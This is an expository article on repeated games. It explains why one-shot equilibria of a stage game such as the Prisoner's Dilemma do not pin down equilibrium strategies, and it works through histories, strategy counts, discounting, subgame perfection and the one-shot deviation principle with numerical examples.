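# Why one-shot equilibrium actions do not determine equilibrium strategies in repeated games

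## Stage games, histories and strategies

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A repeated game is its standard model of a lasting relationship. The same players face the same decision in every round, and before each round they know what everyone did in the earlier ones. Two petrol stations on the same road that set their prices every morning are in roughly this position. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, lists threats and cooperative plans among the features that are new in such relationships compared with one-shot encounters.

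Much of the theory of repeated games builds on the Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, which specifies one action (or one lottery over actions) for each player. A strategy for a repeated game must specify an action after every possible history of play, and the one-shot equilibrium leaves nearly all of those actions unspecified.

### The stage game

The stage game is the game that players face in each round. It consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, so it already reflects everything the player cares about, including any concern for fairness.

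The most famous stage game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the payoff table below, the row player's number comes first in each cell.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A one-shot equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning a combination of actions in which no player could gain by changing only their own action. In this game, if both players cooperate, either can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is the only one-shot equilibrium.

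Players can also randomize, for instance by cooperating with probability one half, but this adds no equilibrium. Defection yields exactly 1 more than cooperation whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so cooperating with probability $p$ lowers a player's expected payoff by $p$. Mutual defection is therefore the only one-shot equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

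### From actions to strategies

When the same two players play twice and each sees the result of round one before round two begins, a strategy can make the second action depend on that result. A larger table in which each player picks a pair of actions (CC, CD, DC or DD) and the payoffs of the two rounds add up leaves out such strategies, because each pair fixes the second action before the first round has happened. For example, it omits the plan "cooperate in round two if and only if the other player cooperated in round one". Krzysztof Apt's lecture-notes chapter *Repeated Games*, which uses the same payoffs, sets out this table and rejects it.

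The table does not show the history, which is the record of what all players did in all earlier rounds. Before round one the history is empty, written ∅. Before round two there are four possible histories, (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D), with the player's own action listed first. Before round three there are sixteen, one for each combination of outcomes in the first two rounds.

A strategy is a rule that gives an action after every possible history. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, write it as a sequence of functions, one per round. If $A_i$ is player $i$'s set of actions and $A$ is the set of all action combinations, then

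$$s_i = (s_i^1, s_i^2, s_i^3, \ldots), \qquad s_i^1 \in A_i, \qquad s_i^t : A^{t-1} \to A_i \ \text{ for } t \geq 2.$$

For example, $s_i^3$ takes the results of rounds one and two and returns an action for round three. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a single function from the set of all histories to actions, which is equivalent because the length of a history shows which round comes next. A strategy of this kind is pure, meaning that it involves no chance. A strategy may also give a lottery over actions after some histories. Sorin points out that, by a theorem of Harold Kuhn's, a player gains nothing over these round-by-round lotteries by drawing a whole pure strategy at random before play starts.

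A strategy must specify an action for every history, including those that could arise only if the player departed from the strategy. In an exercise from Vincent Knight's textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, the row player's plan for a two-round game covers the start and three of the four possible results of round one. The plan is invalid because it has no action for the fourth result, even though that result could occur only if the row player broke the plan in round one.

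Three strategies are common in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Here $j$ is the other player and $a^k$ is the pair of actions in round $k$.

- **Always-defect:** $s_i^t(h) = D$ for every round $t$ and every history $h$. This is a constant strategy, one that gives the same action after every history.
- **Tit-for-tat:** $s_i^1 = C$, and from round two on $s_i^t(a^1, \ldots, a^{t-1}) = a_j^{t-1}$. The player opens with cooperation and then copies the other's last action.
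- **Grim trigger:** $s_i^1 = C$, and from round two on $s_i^t(a^1, \ldots, a^{t-1}) = C$ if $a^k = (C,C)$ in every earlier round $k$, and $D$ otherwise. A single defection by anyone turns the player to defection for good.

In the two-round game each of them is a row of five actions.

| Strategy | ∅ | (C,C) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
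| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |

In a two-round game, tit-for-tat and grim trigger can differ only in what a player does after defecting in round one while the other player cooperated. Definitions of grim trigger vary on this case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* uses a version in which either player's defection is a trigger, so the player defects again, whereas a tit-for-tat player would cooperate. In Apt's chapter, only the opponent's defection is a trigger, so the player goes back to cooperating. Under that definition, the two strategies first differ in round three, when a tit-for-tat player forgives an opponent who defected once and then cooperated, and a grim-trigger player does not. Two grim-trigger players who never slip cooperate throughout under either definition, but the choice of definition matters for whether they are still in equilibrium after a slip.

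### Counting strategies

A strategy must specify an action at each history. Two rounds have 1 + 4 = 5 such decision points, and with two possible actions at each, a player has $2^5 = 32$ pure strategies. The rejected table included only the four in which the second-round action does not depend on what happened in the first round.

The numbers then grow very fast. Three rounds have 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points and $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 pure strategies. With $T$ rounds the number of decision points is

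$$1 + 4 + \cdots + 4^{T-1} = \frac{4^T - 1}{3},$$

which for ten rounds is 349,525. The number of pure strategies is 2 raised to that power, a number with 105,218 digits.

Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, give a much smaller number of strategies for ten rounds, about $10^{308}$. Their formula for $N$ rounds is $2^{2^N - 1}$ because they count only the opponent's past actions as the history, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … decision points. For two rounds, this gives 8 strategies, while counting both players' past actions gives 32.

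Both counts, 8 short plans and 32 full strategies, are right for their purposes. A player who follows a pure strategy can work out their own past actions from the strategy and the opponent's moves, so the opponent's moves are enough to predict play when both players follow their plans. Each short plan stands for four full strategies, which differ only in what the player would do after breaking the plan in round one. Those extra instructions don't affect the score if nobody deviates, but much of the theory of repeated games is about them, because whether a threat is believable depends on what players would do in situations they expect to avoid.

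### Horizons, discounting and average payoffs

A repeated game has a finite horizon when there is a last round that all players know in advance, and an infinite horizon when there is none. With a finite horizon, the payoff of the whole game is usually the sum or plain average of the payoffs from each round. Sums don't work with an infinite horizon because 2 + 2 + 2 + … and 1 + 1 + 1 + … both grow without limit, though anyone would prefer the first stream.

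The usual remedy is a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a payoff one round later. A payoff two rounds later has weight δ², and so on. The discount factor can represent either impatience or the probability that the game continues after each round. In the second case, round $t$ takes place with probability $\delta^{t-1}$, the same as its discount weight. Knight's example is two construction firms that bid for city contracts, where another project comes up with probability δ after each round of bidding. The expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\delta)$, which is 10 when δ = 0.9.

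On the second reading, play is certain to end, and "infinite horizon" means only that no one knows in advance which round will be the last. Sorin describes the discounted game this way, as a finite game of random length in which the players know the probabilities but not the length. Cavounidis and colleagues object that the usual analysis also requires the players to share exact knowledge of δ, which they call "undoubtedly a strong assumption". They therefore study strategies that remain optimal for every sufficiently high δ.

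Discounted sums are awkward to compare with stage-game payoffs, because their size depends on δ. Multiplying by (1 − δ) removes the problem and gives the average payoff,

$$U_i = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1} g_i(a^t),$$

where $g_i(a^t)$ is player $i$'s stage-game payoff in round $t$. The factor puts both games on the same scale, as Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, notes. A player who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2, whatever δ is.

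With δ = 0.9, an always-defect player who meets a grim trigger player gets 3 in round one and 1 in every later round. The discounted sum is 3 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 3 + 9 = 12, and multiplying by 1 − δ = 0.1 gives an average payoff of 1.2. The grim trigger player gets 0 in round one and 1 in every later round, which averages to 0.9.

There is a quicker way to reach the same numbers. The continuation payoff is the average payoff that a player expects from the next round onward, given the history so far. Any average payoff then splits into two parts:

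$$\text{average payoff} = (1-\delta) \times \text{payoff now} + \delta \times \text{continuation payoff}.$$

The defector gets 3 now and a continuation payoff of 1, for a discounted average payoff of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. Almost every argument about repeated games involves a trade-off between these two terms, since an action that raises the current payoff may lower the continuation payoff.

### Equilibrium when the choices are strategies

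The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over with strategies in place of actions. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if no player can raise their payoff in the whole game by switching to any other strategy. For example, it is an equilibrium for both players to always defect, because cooperating in any round against someone who defects whatever happens lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round and does not raise it later.

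To know how badly a player can fare in a repeated game, one needs the minmax payoff. Manea defines it as the lowest payoff that the opponents can hold a player down to when the player anticipates their actions. In symbols,

$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{\alpha_{-i}} \max_{a_i} \, g_i(a_i, \alpha_{-i}),$$

where $\alpha_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions, lotteries included. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability $p$, the player's best reply is to defect, which pays $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$, and the opponent makes this as small as possible by never cooperating. The figure happens to equal the payoff of the one-shot equilibrium. In other games the minmax payoff can be lower than any one-shot equilibrium payoff, and lotteries can matter as well. Suppose a player gets 1 for matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails and 0 otherwise. An opponent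 who settles on one side holds the player to nothing less than 1, while an opponent who tosses a fair coin holds the player to one half.

Even in the repeated game, Nash equilibrium requires strategies to be optimal only along the histories that occur when everyone follows them. These histories are on path, and those that occur only if someone deviates are off path. When two always-defect players meet for ten rounds, ten of the 349,525 possible histories are on path: the empty history and the nine that consist only of mutual defection.

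Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that begin off path. A subgame is the part of the repeated game that begins after a given history, and what a strategy prescribes from then on is a strategy for that subgame. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) credits the concept to Reinhard Selten's work of 1965. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, say its purpose is to eliminate equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

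Two players who always defect are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game and they play it after every history. If the second player instead cooperates in round two when both players cooperated in round one, and defects after every other history, the two strategies are still a Nash equilibrium. The changed instruction applies only if both players deviate in round one, and neither can bring that about alone. But the strategies are no longer subgame perfect, because in the subgame after mutual cooperation the first player still defects, so the second player would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

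## What a one-shot equilibrium leaves undecided

Both players always defecting is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. More generally, repeating any one-shot equilibrium of a stage game after every history is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. But many repeated games also have subgame-perfect equilibria in which the actions in some rounds do not form a one-shot equilibrium.

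### The extension that always works

Let $\alpha^*$ be a one-shot equilibrium, possibly mixed, and let each player $i$ play $s_i(h) = \alpha_i^*$ after every history $h$. These constant strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any horizon and any discount factor. *Notes for Repeated Games* (Modica, 2025) states the result for both finite and infinite horizons.

To prove it, pick any history and any player $i$, and suppose that the others keep to their strategies. From that point on they play $\alpha_{-i}^*$ in every round, no matter what player $i$ does. Since $\alpha^*$ is a one-shot equilibrium, no action earns player $i$ more than $g_i(\alpha^*)$ in any of those rounds. So for any sequence of actions $a_i^1, a_i^2, \ldots$ that player $i$ might try,

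$$(1-\delta)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta^{k-1} g_i(a_i^k, \alpha_{-i}^*) \;\le\; (1-\delta)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta^{k-1} g_i(\alpha^*) \;=\; g_i(\alpha^*),$$

and player $i$ gets exactly $g_i(\alpha^*)$ by sticking to the strategy. With a finite horizon, the same comparison holds round by round for a plain sum. The history was arbitrary, so the strategies are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is what subgame perfection requires.

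The proof works because future play does not depend on today's actions, so players can treat each period as a separate stage game. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, uses the result to show that a repeated game always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since the stage game always has a one-shot equilibrium to repeat.

The players don't even have to repeat the same one-shot equilibrium. Knight's *Repeated Games* proves that any sequence of one-shot equilibria fixed in advance is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. One of the chapter's examples has two pure-strategy one-shot equilibria. One pays the row player 1 and the column player 4, and the other pays them 1 and 2. Over two rounds there are four possible sequences, which give the column player a total of 8, 6, 6 or 4 and the row player 2 every time.

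The converse also holds for strategies that ignore history. If some round of a fixed plan were not a one-shot equilibrium, some player could gain by changing their action in that round, and nobody would react. The one-shot equilibria therefore determine which fixed plans are equilibria, but they may not determine which strategies are equilibria when players respond to the past.

### Opening with something else

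Yang and Rinard give a very small example of what becomes possible when players can respond to the past. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell, and the column player always gets 1.

| | $a_2$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| $b_1$ | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Since the column player is always indifferent, a pair of actions is a one-shot equilibrium whenever the row player is making a best reply. The pure equilibria are $(a_1, a_2)$, which gives the row player 3, and $(b_1, b_2)$, which gives the row player 1. There are also mixed equilibria. If the column player chooses $a_2$ with probability $q$, the row player gets $3q$ from $a_1$ and $1+q$ from $b_1$. The row player's equilibrium payoff is the larger of the two, which can be anything from 1 to 3.

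The pair $(b_1, a_2)$ is not a one-shot equilibrium, because the row player would rather answer $a_2$ with $a_1$ and get 3 instead of 2. Yet it can open a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the two-round game:

- In round one, play $(b_1, a_2)$.
- In round two, play $(b_1, b_2)$ if the row player chose $a_1$ in round one, and $(a_1, a_2)$ otherwise.

Play in round two is a one-shot equilibrium after each of the four possible histories, so neither player can gain by deviating there. In round one, the row player could gain 1 by switching to $a_1$, but would then get 1 instead of 3 in round two. The column player gets 2 in total regardless.

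The players can use the same method to open with $(a_1, b_2)$, where the row player gets 0 and could have had 1. They only need to swap the roles of the row player's two actions in the rule above, so that $a_1$ leads to the good equilibrium and $b_1$ to the bad one. The other two pairs are one-shot equilibria, which the players can simply repeat. Any of the four pairs can therefore open a subgame-perfect equilibrium, with the following totals for the row player.

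| Round one | Round two, if nobody departs | Row player's total | Row player's total after switching in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a_1, a_2)$ | $(a_1, a_2)$ | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| $(b_1, a_2)$ | $(a_1, a_2)$ | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| $(a_1, b_2)$ | $(a_1, a_2)$ | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| $(b_1, b_2)$ | $(b_1, b_2)$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Players can leave a one-shot equilibrium in a repeated game even when doing so benefits neither of them, although people often introduce repeated games as the place where cooperation becomes possible, which suggests otherwise. Here the row player gets 5 in the equilibrium that opens with $(b_1, a_2)$, against 6 from playing $(a_1, a_2)$ twice, and the column player gains nothing from the change. The row player would prefer the equilibrium that plays $(a_1, a_2)$ twice, but 5 is the best total available given how the column player will respond.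 No choice of threat can remove the loss, because opening with $(b_1, a_2)$ gives the row player 2 in round one and round two can add at most 3. The total also can't fall below 4. Deviating to $a_1$ in round one would gain the row player 1, so complying must give at least 1 more in round two than deviating, and even the worst one-shot equilibrium gives 1.

The column player in this example is indifferent, so punishing does not lower that player's payoff, but the argument can also work without such indifference. The MIT *Repeated Games* works through a game with three actions, L, M and R, in which both of the equilibria used are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone from either one does worse.

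| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 5 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The two strict equilibria are (L, L) and (R, R). Suppose both players choose M in round one, then R if both of them did so and L otherwise. Each gets 4 + 3 = 7. Switching to L in round one gives 5 + 1 = 6, so the plan is an equilibrium, and this time both players get more than the 6 they would get from playing the best one-shot equilibrium twice. The same game also has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players open with (M, L) and then play (R, R), while any other opening is followed by (L, L). The row player gets 0 + 3 = 3 and the column player gets 5 + 3 = 8.

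Not every path is possible in equilibrium, though. Players can't play (M, M) and then (L, L), because that gives each of them a total of 5, while a player who switches to L in round one gets 5 in that round and at least the minmax payoff of 3/4 in the next. (The opponent can hold a player to 3/4 by playing L with probability 3/4 and R otherwise.) No equilibrium can end with (M, M) either, because no later round remains in which to punish a deviation.

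A player may even open with an action that is worse than another against everything the opponent could do. In a different example of Knight's, the row player gets 0, 6 or 1 from one action, depending on the column player's choice, and 1, 7 or 5 from the other. No one-shot equilibrium includes the first action. The row player still starts with it in the two-round equilibrium, because the column player then chooses the action that gives the row player 5 in round two instead of 1. The row and column players get totals of 11 and 4, while repeating one-shot equilibria gives them at most 10 and 2. With more rounds the advantage can grow. Yang and Rinard construct a game in which no one-shot equilibrium gives either player more than 2, but $T$ rounds of play can give each of them $3T - 2$. Over ten rounds, that is 28 each, compared with at most 20 from repeating one-shot equilibria.

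All of these equilibria need a choice of endings. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) organises the whole subject around this idea. It treats a repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an "end-game", and measures how much each player stands to lose if the others move from a target equilibrium of the end-game to a punishing one. In the first example, round two is the end-game, and the row player can lose 2 in it, which outweighs the temptation of 1. If round two counted for only δ as much as round one, the threat would be worth 2δ and would still work for any δ of at least 1/2.

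### One path, sixteen equilibria

Mutual defection is the only one-shot equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yang and Rinard work out exactly which two-player stage games allow players to depart from one-shot equilibria in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with a known last round, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is not among them. When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated with a known last round, its one-shot equilibrium determines the equilibrium path but not the equilibrium strategies.

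Suppose the game lasts two rounds, without discounting. In round two, at any history the players actually reach, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, and no later round can make up the loss. Both therefore defect and get 1 each. A player who cooperates in round one could instead defect in both rounds, gaining 1 immediately and still getting at least 1 in round two. Hence in every Nash equilibrium, with or without lotteries, both players defect in both rounds and get a total of 2 each.

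A full strategy has five entries. The path uses two of them, and the other three cover histories that don't occur. Whether each of those three matters for Nash equilibrium depends on who could bring its history about (histories list the player's own action first).

| History | Who must have departed | Nash equilibrium requires | Subgame perfection requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | nobody | D | D |
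| (D, D) | nobody | D | D |
| (D, C) | the opponent | D | D |
| (C, D) | the player | C or D | D |
| (C, C) | both | C or D | D |

Only the constraint after (D, C) needs an argument. Suppose a player responds to an opponent's cooperation in round one by cooperating in round two. The opponent could then cooperate in round one for 0 and defect in round two for 3. That total of 3 exceeds the equilibrium total of 2, so the pair of strategies would not be an equilibrium. If the player instead defects after (D, C), the opponent gets at most 0 + 1 = 1 by cooperating in round one.

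After (C, D) and (C, C), the player has already broken their own plan. The opponent can't cause either history alone, so what the player would do there can't tempt the opponent to deviate, and the player never gets there by following the plan. Either action is therefore allowed after each of these histories, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 of the 32 strategies. Each of the four is a best reply to all four, because an opponent who uses one of them defects in both rounds whatever the player does. There are therefore sixteen Nash equilibria in pure strategies, all with the same path. Only one is subgame perfect, the pair in which both players always defect.

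Together, these four strategies make up a single short plan, "defect, then defect whatever the other player did". It is one of the eight plans that remain when a strategy responds only to the opponent's past actions. Nash equilibrium determines this plan but not the off-path instructions.

The count of four assumes that players do not randomize. Suppose a player cooperates with probability $p$ after (D, C). An opponent who cooperates and then defects expects $0 + 3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. This is no more than the 2 from defecting twice if $p \le 1/2$, so the equilibrium still holds. If players may randomize over whole strategies, eight of the 32 can have positive probability in equilibrium, though both players still defect in both rounds.

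The same limit on generosity applies in longer games. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, points out that defection is unique only on the equilibrium path, and gives the example of a player who defects until the opponent has cooperated ten times, then always cooperates. This strategy is a best reply to an opponent who always defects, since that opponent never cooperates. But the two strategies are not an equilibrium over twenty rounds with the payoffs used here, because the opponent could cooperate for ten rounds at 0 and then defect for ten rounds at 3, which gives 30 instead of 20. With fifteen rounds or fewer, deviating this way gains the opponent nothing, and the two strategies are an equilibrium.

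In the stage game, defection is the best action whatever the other player does, so a player need not predict the opponent's choice. Apt's *Repeated Games* shows that always defecting is not the best reply to every strategy, even with just two rounds. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate and then defect, which earns 2 + 3 = 5, while always defecting earns 3 + 1 = 4. The prediction that both players defect throughout therefore depends on each expecting the other to play an equilibrium strategy.

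A unique one-shot equilibrium does not always determine even the path of play, although it does in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Modica adds a third action, P, which hurts both players. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a lone defector gets 4, mutual defection gives each player 1, and nobody can get more than −1 against an opponent who plays P. Mutual defection is still the only one-shot equilibrium. But if the game is played twice, the players can cooperate in round one and defect in round two, each planning to play P if the other defects early. Complying gives 3 + 1 = 4, and defecting early gives at most 4 − 1 = 3, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame perfect, because P is never a best reply and neither player would want to carry out the threat. Modica's example contradicts Apt's assertion that whenever a stage game has exactly one equilibrium, every Nash equilibrium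 of the finitely repeated game consists of repeating it. The claim holds for subgame-perfect equilibria, and for Nash equilibria in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the one-shot equilibrium already holds each player to the minmax payoff.

### Later actions, responses and selection

There are three different things that a one-shot action can fail to fix, and games differ in which of them stay open.

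A one-shot equilibrium doesn't determine what the players do in later rounds, even if nobody deviates. In the game where the column player always gets 1, suppose the players open with $(a_1, a_2)$. In round two they could play the same pair again, $(b_1, b_2)$, or any of the mixed-strategy equilibria, so the row player's payoff in that round could be anything from 1 to 3. In the two-round Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, both players must defect in round two in any equilibrium.

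A one-shot equilibrium also leaves undecided how players would respond to a deviation. In the two-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Nash equilibrium doesn't determine this response, but subgame perfection does. In the other game, even subgame perfection doesn't. If the players are to open with $(b_1, a_2)$ and then play $(a_1, a_2)$, a deviation by the row player must be followed by a one-shot equilibrium that gives the row player at most 2, and there are infinitely many of those. With an infinite horizon, two grim-trigger players, two tit-for-tat players and two players who cooperate unconditionally all produce the same unbroken cooperation, as the MIT *Repeated Games* notes. The last pair is not even a Nash equilibrium, since either player could defect every time without being punished. Anyone who tries to infer strategies from play in an experiment faces the same problem.

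The third thing left undecided is which equilibrium the players are in. This hardly matters in the two-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because the four strategies are interchangeable and any combination of them gives 2 each in total. It matters a great deal with an infinite horizon. At δ = 0.9, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium with an average payoff of 2 each, since a player who turns to defection averages only 1.2 from that round on. Two always-defect players are also in equilibrium, with an average of 1 each. Apt describes the choice between the two as an obvious coordination problem. If one player uses grim trigger and the other always defects, neither gets the payoff they expected, even though each strategy belongs to an equilibrium. The grim-trigger player would have done better by always defecting, and the always-defect player by cooperating.

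## How a full strategy is tested

People who say that a repeated strategy "beats" the one-shot equilibrium can mean any of three things:

- No player gains by leaving the strategy while the others keep to theirs.
- The strategy pays every player more than repeating the one-shot equilibrium would.
- The strategy earns a player more against some particular opponent.

Any of these can hold without the others. The table gives a player's average payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 3/4. Here and below, grim trigger is the version in which either player's defection leads to permanent defection.

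| Player's strategy | Opponent always defects | Opponent plays grim trigger | Opponent always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Grim trigger | 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two players who always cooperate get 2 each, twice the one-shot equilibrium payoff, but either could gain by defecting. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium but get only 1 each. Two grim-trigger players get 2 each, and neither can gain by switching to another strategy in the table. However, grim trigger earns less than always defecting does against a player who always defects.

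No strategy is best against every opponent here, because the best reply to a constant defector opens with D and the best reply to a grim-trigger player opens with C. A strategy can also outscore its opponent without being a best reply. An always-defect player scores 1.5 against a grim-trigger player's 0.75, but would have scored 2 by cooperating.

The difference between an equilibrium and a good reply matters for experiments too. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots they knew were using grim trigger, and varied the probability that the game continued. The subjects didn't have to guess their opponent's strategy, so whether cooperation was optimal depended only on that probability and the payoffs. This let the researchers separate optimal play from a bias towards or against cooperation, and from strategic mistakes.

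A stable strategy doesn't necessarily bring high payoffs either. The economist Debraj Ray's 2006 *Repeated Games* considers firms that set prices in every round. Repeating the one-shot equilibrium, in which they make no profit, is subgame perfect. Patient firms also have equilibria at the monopoly price, and even at higher prices that earn them less. Ray concludes that the equilibrium concept gives no reason to predict that the firms will reach the most profitable equilibrium.

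The rest of this section is about the claim that no player gains by leaving.

### Changing one action at a time

A direct test of whether a set of strategies is subgame perfect compares each player's strategy with every alternative after every history. A player has 32 pure strategies in the two-round Prisoner's Dilemma and infinitely many with an infinite horizon. The one-shot deviation principle makes the test manageable. A set of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player, after any history, can gain by changing only the action at that history and then returning to their strategy.

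A player who deviates once and then "returns to the strategy" takes the actions the strategy prescribes after that deviation, which may differ from the actions the player would otherwise have taken. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* stresses that the rest of the strategy stays fixed, not the rest of the actions. A grim-trigger player who defects once and then returns to grim trigger will defect forever, because the player's own defection is a trigger.

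In *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, Ray traces the result to a 1965 paper by David Blackwell on dynamic programming, the study of how one person should make a long series of linked decisions. The result applies to games because each player faces such a one-person problem once the other players' strategies are fixed.

Changing a single action is one way of deviating from a strategy, so no player can gain by it in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The principle also includes the converse, that if players can't gain from any single change, they can't gain from a combination of changes either.

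Suppose no single change to a strategy σ raises a player's payoff, but after some history another strategy σ′ gives that player a higher payoff than σ. With a finite horizon, the proof works backwards from the last point where σ′ differs from σ.

1. Find the last round in which σ′ differs from σ. From the next round on, the two strategies agree.
2. At any history in that last round, σ′ is therefore just σ with one action changed. By assumption this change does not gain, so Sally can put the original action back without lowering her payoff from that round on. Her earlier payoffs stay the same, so her total does not fall either.
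3. The new strategy, σ″, differs from σ only in earlier rounds. Repeat the step with σ″, and so on back to the starting history.

Every step leaves Sally's payoff at least as high as before, and the last one brings her back to σ:

$$U(\sigma) \ge \cdots \ge U(\sigma'') \ge U(\sigma') > U(\sigma).$$

That is impossible, so σ′ cannot exist.

Step 2 assumes that if a change doesn't hurt Sally from round ten on, it also doesn't hurt her as judged from round one. Ray lists this as a separate condition called consistency. Discounted sums satisfy it, but a person's preferences violate it if she ranks two futures one way in advance and the opposite way when the time comes.

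The principle works only if the test covers off-path histories. Suppose that a player facing a grim-trigger opponent plans to cooperate after every history, and let δ = 0.4. Following the plan gives an average payoff of 2. Defecting once and then cooperating again gives 3 followed by 0 forever, which averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so no single change on path is profitable. But defecting in every round averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. The profitable single change is off path, after the player has defected and the opponent has begun defecting forever. Cooperating as planned then gives 0, while defecting in just one of those rounds raises the average from that round on to 0.6.

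For the same reason, passing the test is necessary for subgame perfection but not for Nash equilibrium, as Dall'Ara points out in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions*.

With an infinite horizon, Sally may depart from σ in infinitely many rounds, and then there is no last change to start from. Ray's lecture summary gives a one-person game in which the principle fails for this reason. In every round a woman chooses a or b, and she gets 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If she plans to choose b in every round, she gets 0, and switching to a in a single round still gives her 0. Choosing a in every round would give her 1.

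Discounting rules out such cases because it limits how much distant rounds can affect the average payoff. Suppose Sally's changes raise her average payoff by some amount $g > 0$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rounds after round $K$ have a total weight of $\delta^K$ in the average payoff, and stage-game payoffs differ by at most 3. Sally therefore loses at most $3\delta^K$ if she undoes her changes after round $K$. If $K$ is large enough, this loss is less than $g/2$, so she keeps more than half of her gain with changes in only finitely many rounds, and the backward argument applies. For example, with δ = 3/4 and a gain of 0.1, she can keep only the changes in the first 15 rounds, since 3 × 0.75¹⁵ is about 0.04.

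Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, calls this property by its general name, continuity at infinity. It means that if two courses of play agree for long enough, their payoffs are nearly the same whatever happens afterwards. Discounted payoffs have the property whenever the stage-game payoffs are bounded. The usual definition requires one cutoff that works for all courses of play, but Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*, prove the principle with a cutoff that may vary from one course of play to another. The difference doesn't matter for the repeated games here, since a single $K$ works for every course of play.

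### The stage game with the future added

The principle turns the test of a repeated strategy back into a question about one-shot equilibria, though of a different game. Fix everyone's strategies and a history $h$. If the players now choose the action combination $a$ and follow their strategies afterwards, player $i$ gets

$$(1-\delta)\, g_i(a) + \delta\, V_i(h, a),$$

where $V_i(h,a)$ is the continuation payoff after $h$ and then $a$. Writing this number in each cell in place of $g_i(a)$ produces a new one-round game. The MIT *Repeated Games* calls it the augmented stage game. Strategies are subgame perfect exactly when, after every history, the actions they prescribe are a Nash equilibrium of the augmented stage game at that history.

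The augmented game has the same equilibria as the stage game when strategies ignore history, because the continuation payoff is then the same in every cell. Strategies that respond to history make the continuation payoff differ between cells, which can create new equilibria.

Take two grim-trigger players with δ = 3/4. There are infinitely many histories, but only two cases to check.

If nobody has defected yet, mutual cooperation now leads to a continuation payoff of 2, and anything else leads to 1. The four cells for the row player are:

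- (C, C): 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 2
- (C, D): 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75
- (D, C): 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5
- (D, D): 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0.75, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

This is now a coordination game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who expects cooperation prefers to cooperate (2 against 1.5) and a player who expects defection prefers to defect (1 against 0.75). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Grim trigger prescribes mutual cooperation at these histories, so it passes the test there.

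If somebody has already defected, the continuation payoff is 1 whatever happens now.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1.25, 1.25 | 0.75, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

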